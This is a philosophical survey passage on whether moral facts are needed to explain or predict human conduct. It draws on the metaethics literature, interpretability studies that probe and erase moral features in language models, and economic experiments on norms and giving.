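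*The arc of the moral universe* (Cohen 1997) gives the most developed historical example. Cohen argues that the injustice of slavery itself, as well as people's belief that slavery was wrong, contributed to its end. Slavery conflicted with the basic interests of slaves, which made it harder to sustain. It was unjust because slaves could not have freely and reasonably agreed to it. Cohen also thinks that this injustice partly explains the moral convictions of those who opposed slavery.

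The interests of slaves are enough to explain why they resisted and ran away, and why their owners had to spend so much on force. Leiter points out that we can define these interests without moral terms, for example as what people would want under suitable conditions. Cohen answers that calling slavery unjust conveys something that describing a conflict of interests does not. Thieves have an interest in there being no locks, but their complaint about locks is unlikely to win over anyone else. An impartial person could accept a slave's complaint, which might explain why people who were not slaves joined the opposition to slavery. But they joined only once they came to see the complaint as justified, so this part of the explanation depends on their attitudes.

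The injustice of slavery also does not easily explain the timing of abolition. Slavery was unjust for thousands of years before large movements arose against it, and something that hardly changes cannot on its own explain a change. One answer, from Sturgeon's version of the argument, is that slavery in Europe and North America was unusually bad in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Historians have offered other answers. Leiter reports that Thomas Haskell emphasized the growth of national and international markets, which made slavery more visible and changed people's sense of responsibility. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* says that opponents of the slave trade worked to draw attention to what everyone knew but preferred not to think about. These accounts require that people came to believe slavery was wrong, but it is unclear whether they also require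 that it was wrong.

Cohen's title comes from Martin Luther King's remark that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends towards justice, but his claim is more modest than the title might suggest. Christopher Brown, a historian of abolition interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the end of slavery suggests that moral progress is far from inevitable. Cohen can agree, since injustice could have contributed to the end of slavery without guaranteeing it.

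### Program explanation

Another argument for moral explanations uses the distinction between process and program explanations that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit drew in 1990. Suppose a glass container cracks because the water in it has reached 100°C. In a process explanation, we identify the molecules that struck the glass and cracked it. In a program explanation, we cite the temperature, which ensured that some molecules or other would have enough momentum to crack the glass, though the temperature itself did not strike it. More generally, suppose a property *P* can take any of the forms *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, any of which would have produced an effect *E*. If the actual form was *r*₃, the process explanation includes only *r*₃. From the program explanation, we learn that *E* would have happened anyway if *P* had taken the form *r*₁ or *r*₂.

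Injustice may work the same way. If the South African government had imposed slightly different restrictions that were just as unjust, people would still have protested. A list of the actual laws does not convey this. Brink thinks the many possible sets of restrictions have nothing in common except that all amount to racial oppression. If he is right, we lose information when we replace the general term with a list.

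But the explanation from perceived injustice is just as general. "Most people believed that the state was cheating them" can also be true under many different sets of laws, and unlike "the laws were unjust", it also covers the landowners who riot over a fair tax. Program explanation therefore helps the realist against a rival who can only list particular laws, but not against one who describes people's interests and attitudes in equally general terms.

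Philosophers also dispute whether a property's appearance in a program explanation is a reason to believe that the property exists. Alexander Miller applied the idea to moral properties in 2003 and concluded that it did not help the realist. Program explanations are useful to people who do not know the details. A being who knew what every molecule would do in every possible situation would not need to mention the temperature. Miller thinks we should decide what exists by the explanations such a being would give, not by those that suit our limitations. Mark Nelson defended the argument from program explanation against Miller in 2006.

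Sinclair notes that Miller's standard would allow limited beings like us to infer very little. He prefers the weaker conclusion that a property's place in a good explanation gives us some reason to believe in it, though we might not have that reason if we knew more. This seems a sensible compromise, since few people would stop believing in temperature because an all-knowing being could explain things without it. Miller's worry also applies to predictive indispensability, which depends on the limits a predictor works under.

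### Explanations that are not causal

Roberts leaves open whether moral explanations are causal, so a non-naturalist could argue for moral properties in the way Baker used the cicadas to argue for numbers, without claiming that moral properties affect anyone's senses. In one of Roberts's examples, Donald shouts "This is utter rubbish" during a visiting speaker's talk. The audience is embarrassed and annoyed because he was rude. An exact description of what he shouted would not explain why a rude gesture would have had the same effect.

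A critic can use supervenience to object that rudeness is nothing over and above the non-evaluative facts. Following an argument of Jackson's, the critic imagines a complete non-evaluative description of every possible rude act, together with the world in which it occurs. Call these descriptions *D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃ and so on, and join them with "or" to form one enormous description:

*D*\* = *D*₁ or *D*₂ or *D*₃ or …

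An act is rude if and only if *D*\* is true of it. The critic concludes that the word "rude" is just a convenient way to pick out the property that *D*\* describes.

Roberts replies that *D*\* explains nothing. Each of its parts describes an entire world, including the positions of distant stars and the volume of Donald's voice, without indicating which details annoyed the audience. The critic therefore has to find something that rude acts have in common, describe it without evaluative terms, and show that it explains the audience's reactions equally well. Roberts sees no reason to expect this to succeed unless one already believes that evaluative properties are reducible.

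In Donald's case, a plausible candidate is that he broke a rule of conduct that the audience accepted. This covers both shouts and gestures, and it explains why the same shout would not have bothered an audience at a debating club where people expect heckling. Roberts could answer that Donald would not have been rude at the debating club. But then rudeness depends partly on what people accept, much as the price of a diamond depends on what people think it is worth. An explanation that appeals to rudeness could therefore be indispensable without supporting moral facts that are independent of what anyone thinks. To support those, Roberts would need an example in which the audience's attitudes could not explain the same things.

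### Whether moral explanations are the best ones

Leiter complains that Harman and Sturgeon debated whether moral facts are relevant to explanations, when a realist who relies on inference to the best explanation has to show that moral facts belong to the best ones. His two main criteria for the best explanation are simplicity and consilience, a theory's ability to explain many different kinds of facts. He finds it a bit of a joke to say that Hitler acted as he did because he was morally depraved, since this repeats what we wanted explained. He contrasts this explanation with Erik Erikson's psychological study of Hitler, which does not appeal to moral facts.

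To explain moral judgments in general, Leiter draws on Freud and evolutionary theory. Freud held that conscience develops when children turn their aggression against themselves. Evolutionary biologists hold that a disposition to help relatives can spread because relatives tend to share the genes for it. Leiter concedes that Freud's theory is controversial. The biology is better supported, but by itself it does more to explain why people help their relatives than why a stranger condemns the burning of a cat. Leiter adds that even if both theories failed, that would not be reason enough to accept moral explanations, since empirical researchers have made no use of them.

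He also considers how historians explain the end of racial segregation in the United States. They usually cite the political power Black Southerners gained by moving north, the frustration of Black veterans of the Second World War when segregation kept them from benefits they had earned, and American leaders' need to win support in Africa and Asia during the Cold War. A realist could reply that the veterans' frustration was a response to injustice, which the historians have described without using the word. But the veterans' sense of grievance would help explain what they did whether or not moral realism is true.

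Sinclair's objection applies even if some moral explanations are the best available. These explanations contain words such as "unjust", and the realist needs the further claim that such a word refers to a property. An expressivist can instead say that it expresses an attitude. Suppose that David says injustice caused the protests in South Africa, and that in calling a regime unjust he expresses his disapproval of it. His moral standards lead him to disapprove of all and only those regimes that have at least one of three non-moral properties, *I*₁, *I*₂ and *I*₃. Someone who knows his standards can infer from his remark that the regime had at least one of these properties, and that any of them would have led to protests. The listener learns everything that a program explanation was supposed to convey, although on this account "unjust" does not refer to a moral property.

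Realists might reply that we should normally assume that words in good explanations refer to properties, as we do with "round" or "six foot tall". Sinclair answers that we can assume this for ordinary words because there is no plausible alternative account of them, but that expressivism offers one for moral words. The realist therefore needs an independent argument against expressivism, and the appeal to explanation then adds nothing. He concludes that one can consistently accept that some moral explanations are good and reject moral realism.

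He does suggest one kind of evidence that could favour the realist. If someone used moral words in explanations while completely indifferent to right and wrong, those words could hardly express the speaker's approval or disapproval. For example, a spy who doesn't care about right and wrong might report that the injustice of a regime will soon cause a revolt, and his report may be accurate and useful to his superiors. An expressivist could still say that the spy is using "injustice" to refer to whatever the regime's subjects condemn.

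## What it means for a network to need a moral feature

A spy who reports that injustice will soon cause a revolt helps his superiors to predict it, whatever injustice does or does not explain. An argument from neural networks also starts from prediction. Its key claim is that a network needs a moral feature to predict what people will say and do, and "needs" can mean several things. Take the direction for wrongness in the train example:

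1. The direction is *readable* if a probe can tell from the network's activity whether a story describes a wrongful act.
2. It is *used* if changing the activity along it changes what the network predicts about the onlookers.
3. It is *necessary to the network* if the network predicts the onlookers' reactions worse without it, and by more than when researchers remove some other direction.
4. It is *predictively indispensable* if every equally accurate predictor that works within the same limits has a feature that responds to the same moral distinction.

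A feature can reach each of these grades without reaching the next. A probe may detect whether a story is in the past tense, even though the tense doesn't affect whether the onlookers object. A network may use the wrongness direction but be able to make the same prediction without it, such as by recognizing phrases that usually describe theft. And even if one network fails without the direction, another might predict equally well from features for ownership and consent.

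An indispensability argument requires the strongest grade. If the second network exists, predicting the onlookers' behavior does not require a wrongness feature, no matter how badly the first network performs without one. The network must also compute the feature as an intermediate step toward its prediction. Otherwise, wherever people condemn all and only wrongful acts, any accurate prediction of condemnation would itself count as a moral feature.

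### Why only a limited predictor could need moral facts

Let *B* be what the onlookers do, *M* the moral status of the act, and *N* all the non-moral facts. The uncertainty about *B* that remains for an ideal predictor who knows *N* is the entropy *H*(*B* | *N*), which is that predictor's average penalty, −log₂ *p*. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The information that *M* adds once the predictor knows *N* is

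*I*(*B*; *M* | *N*) = *H*(*B* | *N*) − *H*(*B* | *N*, *M*).

If supervenience is true, then *M* = *f*(*N*). An ideal predictor that has *N* can work out *M*, so giving it *M* as well doesn't improve its predictions. *H*(*B* | *N*) and *H*(*B* | *N*, *M*) are therefore equal, and *I*(*B*; *M* | *N*) = 0.

*M* can therefore help only a predictor that lacks some of the non-moral facts or cannot work out what follows from them. This is not evidence against moral facts. Temperature likewise adds nothing for the all-knowing being in Miller's argument, and the result would be zero even if wrongness caused every reaction on the train.

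Networks have both limitations. A short story about a purse leaves out most of what happened, and a moral feature cannot supply the missing details, because after training the network computes each of its features from the text by fixed rules. If *X* is the text and *Z* is the feature, then *Z* = *g*(*X*), and *I*(*B*; *Z* | *X*) = 0 for the same reason as before. A moral feature inside a network can therefore help only by making the information already in the text easier to use.

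### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to measure this kind of help. Its opening example is someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they are useless to an ordinary reader.

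Xu and colleagues therefore begin by choosing a family *V* of predictors that the reader may use. *H*<sub>V</sub>(*B* | *X*) is the lowest average penalty, −log *p*, that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees *X*. The usable information in *X* about *B* is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers that penalty:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *B*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*B* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*B* | *X*),

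where ∅ means that the predictor sees nothing. If *V* contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's measure again, and no processing of *X* can increase it. With a smaller family, processing can increase it, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which create no new information but can make existing information more usable.

Suppose that a passenger asks the woman with the purse whether it is hers, and that people blame her exactly when what she says mismatches what she knows. There are four cases, which we can take to be equally likely:

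| She says it is hers (*s*) | She knows it is hers (*k*) | Mismatch (*m*) | People blame her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

A logistic predictor computes a score, *z* = *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*k* + *c*, and gives blame the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). To predict blame correctly, it would need high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the first and last. But for any choice of weights, the two middle scores have the same sum as the other two, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. The best it can do is a score of zero in every row, which gives blame a probability of one half and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as with no inputs.

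*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from networks, proves the general result that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average input is the same in every class. Here the average of (*s*, *k*) is (½, ½) both in the cases where people blame her and in those where they don't.

If the predictor also receives the mismatch, *m*, the score *z* = 10(2*m* − 1) leaves less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty, and larger weights bring this as close to zero as we like. Adding the mismatch to *s* and *k* provides 1 more bit of usable information but no more Shannon information.

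Even so, the logistic predictor does not need the mismatch in particular. It would do equally well with the product *sk*, which is 1 only when she truthfully says that the purse is hers, because the score 10(2*s* + 2*k* − 4*sk* − 1) is also high in the middle rows and low in the others. It needs some feature beyond *s* and *k*, but several would work. A network with one more layer can compute such a feature itself.

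The mismatch between what the woman says and what she knows is also non-moral. An error theorist, who thinks that nothing is ever wrong, can compute it as easily as anyone else. The example shows how a limited predictor can need an intermediate concept, but that concept is not a moral one. A realist would have to find behaviour that a limited predictor can predict better with a moral feature than with any non-moral one. The predictor's limits matter to this comparison, much as workability mattered to critics who compared Field's number-free physics with ordinary physics.

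### Moral judgment or any judgment

A component that responds to moral distinctions may also respond to other distinctions. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) observe in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has a moral topic, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that affects how a model completes the sentence could be responding to any of these properties.

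The researchers studied 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion weights: seven base models and their instruct versions. They focused on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Using an earlier set of prompts, they selected the ten heads in each model whose effects differed most between moral and neutral material. They then tested these heads on new phrases, because components nearly always look more specialized on the material used to select them.

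The new phrases came in minimal pairs, in which the two phrases differ by one to three tokens. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In one etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the use of evidence, and descriptive pairs concern how good a thing is, such as the taste of strawberries. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 that met a preset standard of agreement: 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms and 40 descriptive pairs. The annotators' moral ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

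The researchers scored a model's output by adding up the probabilities of 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 unfavourable ones, such as "wrong". The model's preference is the difference in this score between the better and worse versions of a pair. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse version, replaced that head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. For each pair, a head's share is the absolute value of its effect divided by the sum of the absolute effects of all heads.

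If the ten heads specialized in morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) when it ended in "is". Without the word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not merely detecting that word. In those prompts, they also had the same share on pairs about norms as on phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which do not concern anyone's conduct.

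Liga and colleagues then removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The table gives the typical percentage of the preference that disappeared:

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Pairs about other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is morally" | 23 | 28 |
| Two example sentences, then the phrase and "is" | 18 | 21 |
| The phrase and "is", with no examples | 24 | 22 |
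| The phrase and "is socially" | 37 | 35 |
| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30 | 35 |
| A choice between two labelled options | 24 | 21 |

They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark, half of them labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads cut the difference in score between the two groups by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. But a smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. If every acceptable scenario still scores above every unacceptable one, the model separates them as well as it did before.

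Most of these networks therefore need the ten heads, at least to keep their verdicts as strong as they were. But the heads are used for evaluation in general, so anyone who inferred moral facts from the networks' need for them would have to infer facts of etiquette on the same grounds. As Donald's case suggested, rudeness depends partly on what people accept.

The models also contain information about morality in particular. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they ranked the annotators' standard as the most probable of five in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. In the eight models with up to 3 billion weights, the researchers found the direction associated with moral words. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models, and reduced the preference on other pairs less or not at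 all. This is the best evidence so far that a specifically moral feature is necessary to a network, though the effect is small.

Other components that seemed moral turned out to respond to something else. Most of the sparse-autoencoder features that had separated moral from neutral prompts responded to the word "morally". When a prompt ended with that word, descriptive phrases activated these features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as moral phrases did. In four Llama models, removing the neurons that responded most differently to moral pairs weakened the moral preference by 5 to 9 per cent. But these neurons responded more to danger than to the wrong done to someone else, since removing them weakened the preference about as much in pairs where a driver leaves her own seatbelt unfastened as in pairs where she leaves her child's unfastened.

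Results like these are a reason to be careful with labels. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) counts the neurons whose automatically generated descriptions mention ethics, and treats whether those neurons cause the model's moral output as a separate question.

### Directions for separate moral concerns

Yu and colleagues examined a different set of 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They tested their directions for five moral concerns on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern. In all seven base models, all five directions separated moral posts from a comparison set, though sometimes by a small margin. The researchers report only that a moral post outscored a comparison post at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

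Later training therefore changed the directions without creating them. For example, it made care easier to separate in one Llama model and all five concerns harder to separate in one Qwen model.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models by adding to the directions while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The directions can therefore be read, and the models use them, at least to answer questionnaires. Steering cannot show that the models need the directions, because adding to a direction does not show what a model would do without it.

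Reblitz-Richardson's probes for six moral concerns each classified all their test sentences correctly at some layer, though with only 16 sentences per concern, this is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. More interestingly, the six moral directions partly align. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. It averaged 0.26 between the moral directions, compared with 0.013 between the directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense and topic, tested in the same way. The moral directions evidently have something in common, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that it is emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also upsetting.

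The directions appeared early in training, with probe accuracy rising from chance before training to about 97 per cent after 5,000 steps. But when Reblitz-Richardson grouped the network's activity on moral sentences by similarity, without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the six concerns. So a probe can detect a distinction that plays little part in how the network's activity is organized.

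The probes show only that the directions are readable. A preliminary experiment deleted each direction from a model with 7 billion weights. This degraded the model's continuations of text about the corresponding concern more than its other continuations, and the gap was larger in later layers. The experiment did not include a comparison with deleting random directions, so the result is only weak evidence that the model uses or needs these directions.

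### When a network makes up for what researchers remove

Suppose a network predicts condemnation from whichever of two signals is stronger, one carried by the wrongness direction and the other by a group of neurons that duplicates it. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both ruins the prediction. If a network compensates like this, ablation makes a feature look less important than it is. Liga and colleagues measured each head's effect with all the others in place, and they note that these effects may not add up to the effect of all the heads together. In two instruct models, removing the ten heads strengthened the preference when the model had to choose between two options. Compensation could explain this, but so could other disturbances.

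If a duplicate of the wrongness feature takes over after the original is removed, the network still depends on moral information. The network can do without the moral feature if it uses information about ownership and consent instead. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a new probe after the removal and checking whether it can still detect wrongness.

The method in *LEACE* was designed to prevent such a probe from detecting the concept. It changes the activity as little as possible while making its average the same whether or not the concept is present. The theorem that explained the logistic predictor's failure implies that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. *LEACE* applies the method to every layer in turn, so that a later layer cannot pick up what an earlier one still carries. A nonlinear classifier might still find traces of the concept.

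Removal can also make a feature look more important than it is. Deleting part of a network's activity may leave the network in a state that never occurred during training, so that later layers do badly at everything. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effects of random removals and with performance on tasks unrelated to morality.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, computed a morality direction *v* from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones, and compared models' moral ratings of other actions with people's ratings. Removing the direction from the models' activity *h* had no reliable effect, so they subtracted it twice, replacing *h* with *h* − 2(*v*·*h*)*v*. If the activity extends 3 units along *v*, removal reduces this to 0 and double subtraction turns it into −3, so the activity for a good deed now points towards bad ones. After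 double subtraction, the models' ratings agreed less well with people's.

That result shows that the models use the direction, but not that they need it. Similarly, a hiker who trusts a compass that points south will get lost, even if she could have found her way by the sun.

A moral feature can also make a network worse at predicting people's judgments. Cho and colleagues asked models to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10. One Qwen model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop. People's grammar ratings were almost unrelated to their moral ratings, but the model's grammar ratings depended partly on morality. Subtracting the morality direction corrected this.

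### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have erased moral features from a network and measured how much worse it then predicts what people write or choose. Cho and colleagues come closest, since they compare models' ratings of actions with human ratings, but they asked the models to rate the actions, not to predict how people would rate them. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether manipulating features associated with altruism changes a model's outputs. A model might make more selfish choices after such a change and still predict correctly that most people would share. Studies that add moral information to a predictor of human conduct show whether the information improves prediction, but not whether a network fails without it.

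*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of the right kind on stories. The researchers looked for components of three language models that become more active the more a text resembles a narrative. They then removed sets of these components and measured how much the models' next-token prediction loss rose on 394 texts that people had rated for how much they resembled a narrative. When the components were sparse-autoencoder features, the correlation between the rise in loss and the narrative rating was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with close to zero for random sets of the same size. The models therefore rely on these sets of features to predict narrative text in particular.

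A moral version could use passages in which people describe what someone did and then judge it. Researchers would erase the moral direction from every layer and measure how much the penalty rises on the words that express the judgment. It should rise more than when they erase random directions, and more than it does on passages where people judge manners or taste. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison with manners will be the harder test, since most of the mechanisms they found are used in both kinds of judgment.

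Even a clear success would show only that the feature is necessary to the networks tested. To find out whether it is predictively indispensable, researchers could train new networks with the same data, size and computing time while preventing them from forming the feature. If one of them predicted people's behavior equally well, the feature would be dispensable. If none did, that would be evidence of indispensability, but a better-designed network might still succeed without the feature. A short proof covers every possible choice of weights for the logistic predictor, but nobody has a comparable proof for networks with billions of weights.

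Agreement between existing models is weaker evidence than it may appear. Liga and colleagues found the same organization in all 14 models they studied, but these models share a basic design and all learned from large collections of human writing. The researchers leave open whether the organization comes from this shared training approach or would appear in language models generally.

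## How moral information helps predict human conduct

A moral feature is useful to a network only if moral information helps it predict people, and whether it helps depends on what the network is predicting. An onlooker on a train may think it right to stop a thief, expect that nobody will, and then do it herself. Her moral judgment, her expectation of others and her own action are different things, and a network that predicts one of them well may predict another poorly.

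"Moral information" can also mean several things: what one person thinks is right, what a community regards as appropriate, which details of a case people respond to when they judge it, or whether the act really is right. Nobody can measure the last of these without relying on someone's judgment, so in practice researchers who give a predictor moral information are giving it information about people's judgments or about what those judgments depend on.

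### Predicting judgments

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's. Three models from later in 2025 had slightly larger errors but still did better than at least 98 per cent of the participants.

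The comparison favours the models, because the models had to estimate the average rating while the participants gave their own. Suppose a participant knows that the average rating for crying on a bus is 4, but sees nothing wrong with it and answers 7. Her answer counts as an error of 3 points. The averages had a median standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings each, which implies that individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Even participants who knew the average exactly would therefore often have given ratings that differed from it by more than a point. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm, but they also suggest giving people and models the same task in future.

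Most of these scenarios concern manners rather than right and wrong. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgments. A representative sample of 727 Americans rated 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and the ratings of four language models correlated with the human averages at 0.93 to 0.97. Half the scenarios were new versions that changed details such as the harm done or the person's intentions. The correlations for these were still 0.89 to 0.95, so the models were not just repeating answers to familiar questions.

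An average rating doesn't show how much people disagree. To estimate that, researchers have often asked a model the same question hundreds of times and treated its answers as a sample of the population, but the answers tend to vary less than people's do. Dillion and colleagues asked models directly for the standard deviation of people's ratings, or for the share of people who would choose each rating. These estimates were generally closer to the real distribution than the answers from asking the question 500 times. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual values.

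Predicting who would hold which view was much harder. The researchers gave a Llama model the age, sex, country, education, religion and other characteristics of people who had answered a survey about family values in 32 countries. Its predictions correlated with those people's answers at only 0.28, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variance. When two people judge the same case differently, a predictor cannot work out which of them will condemn it from facts about the case alone, moral or otherwise, and also needs to know something about the people.

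### Finding out what judgments depend on

Predicting a judgment accurately does not reveal what the judgment depends on. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used a neural network to find variables that a simpler model had missed. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They trained the network on these decisions, compared its predictions with those of the simpler, interpretable model, and looked for the dilemmas where the two differed most.

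The researchers compared the simple model with the network because individual decisions are too noisy to show the simple model's errors clearly. Suppose 70 per cent of people would spare a certain group and the simple model predicts 60 per cent. One visitor's decision counts as 1 or 0, so it differs from the prediction by +0.4 or −0.6, which hides the true gap of 0.1. A network that has learned from a huge number of similar decisions may predict close to 0.7, which makes the gap visible. The researchers could then guess which variable was missing, add it to the simple model and repeat the comparison. In this way they found, for example, that people hold children less responsible than adults for crossing the road illegally.

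Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum, in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, later divided the task differently. A language model extracted the morally relevant features of a situation, and a separate cognitive model used those features to predict people's judgments. This method was 18 percentage points more accurate than the previous best on a set of questions about when it is acceptable to break a rule.

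This research is the most direct way to learn which moral information is needed to predict people's judgments. So far, that information consists of facts like a pedestrian's age and whether she crossed legally, which are moral variables only in the sense that people's moral judgments depend on them.

### Appropriateness and giving

Experiments with money test whether moral information also helps predict what people do. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with an anonymous stranger who has no say. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) compares two versions of this game. In the giving version, the decider starts with $10, the stranger starts with nothing, and the decider may give away any whole number of dollars. In the taking version, both start with $5, and the decider may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven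 final divisions, so a prediction based only on the final payoffs would have to be the same for both.

The researchers first asked 199 people who would not play the game to rate how socially appropriate each choice was. Raters could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating in their session, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of their personal opinion. On a scale from −1 to 1, keeping $8 averaged −0.44 when it meant giving $2 and −0.67 when it meant taking $3. An equal split scored about 0.9 in both versions.

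Krupka and Weber used these ratings to predict that more people would split the money equally in the taking version, and that those who kept more than half would be more likely to keep everything. They then observed the choices of 106 other people. Among those who kept at least half, 17 per cent split the money equally in the giving version and 37 per cent did so in the taking version. Among those who kept more than half, 40 per cent kept everything in the giving version and 52 per cent did so in the taking version.

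The researchers also estimated how much people care about appropriateness compared with money. If a choice leaves the decider with π dollars and has an appropriateness rating of *N*, its value to the decider is

*u* = βπ + γ*N*,

and the probability of a choice is proportional to e<sup>*u*</sup>. The weights that best fitted the choices were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from a rating of −1 to a rating of 1 adds 2γ to the value of a choice, as much as an extra 2γ/β = $5.66 would. With these weights and the average ratings, the formula gives the following percentages:

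| The stranger receives | Giving version, formula | Giving version, actual | Taking version, formula | Taking version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| $1 to $4 | 48 | 46 | 40 | 28 |
| $5 | 19 | 15 | 27 | 33 |
| More than $5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The formula correctly predicts the direction of the change but underestimates its size. The close agreement in some rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted the weights to these same choices. Their correct prediction of the direction is better evidence, because they made it beforehand from the ratings of people who never played. When they fitted the formula to two earlier experiments, they estimated the value of acting appropriately at $5.68 in one and $2.67 in the other. They regard people's willingness to pay for appropriateness as fairly stable, but the second figure suggests that it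 may vary.

In the first of those earlier experiments, deciders could decline to play, take the $10 and leave the stranger unaware that there was anything to share. Krupka and Weber's raters gave this option an average of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing the standard game and keeping everything, although the stranger gets nothing either way. When this option was available, people shared about half as much on average.

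The moral information in these experiments is what a group recognizes as appropriate. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that deciders, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, which suggests that the method measures something they share rather than each person's interests. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used the same method and found that people rated offers in the dictator game as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did.

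Ratings and choices could also be correlated because both depend on something else. People might dislike taking money from a stranger for some reason other than thinking it inappropriate, and that dislike could lead them both to avoid it and to call it inappropriate. To rule this out, researchers would have to change what people think is right and see whether their choices change too.

### Changing what seems right

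In *Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018), a player chooses between two ways of paying three people, including themselves. The more equal option gives each person 13 cents. The other pays more in total, with 15 cents for the player who chooses, 23 for a second person and 13 for a third.

In one wording, all three people start with 13 cents, and players can choose "to be nice", which earns them 2 cents and the second person 10. In the other, the three start with 15, 23 and 13 cents, and being nice means giving up 2 cents so that everyone has 13. The options and payoffs are identical, but the second wording applies the label "to be nice" to the equal option instead of the unequal one. Under the first wording, 5.6 per cent of players chose equality, compared with 47.2 per cent under the second.

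Several features of the design point to perceived rightness as the explanation:

- **The payoffs do not change.** If people cared only about their own earnings, equality and the total payout, the wording would make no difference.
- **The other two people decide nothing.** Players therefore cannot be responding to a guess about how the others will act, as they might in a game where everyone chooses.
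- **The wording changes what people think is right.** Capraro and Rand asked 369 other people which option was morally right. With the first wording, 86.4 per cent chose the unequal option, and with the second, 76.8 per cent chose the equal one.
- **Beliefs about what is usual make little difference.** In another experiment, the researchers told players what five earlier players had chosen. With the second wording, 65.9 per cent chose equality after learning that four of the five had done so, and 53.6 per cent after learning that only one had. With the first wording, the figures were 11.7 and 16.2 per cent.

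Players who chose the "nice" option were also more generous in a separate dictator game. When being nice meant choosing equality, those who chose it gave away 40 per cent of their money, compared with 19 per cent for the rest. When it meant choosing the larger total, the figures were 30 and 17 per cent. Knowing whether someone tends to do what seems right to them is therefore more useful for predicting their generosity than knowing only that they prefer equal outcomes.

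The design does not isolate perceived rightness perfectly, because the two wordings differ in the starting amounts as well as the label. Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, identified two further problems. The option with the larger total also paid the player more, and a preference for taking action could be mistaken for a preference for doing the right thing. They designed a new test to avoid these problems, registered their plan in advance and recruited 801 people. The results again indicated that people give in the dictator game because they want to do what is morally right.

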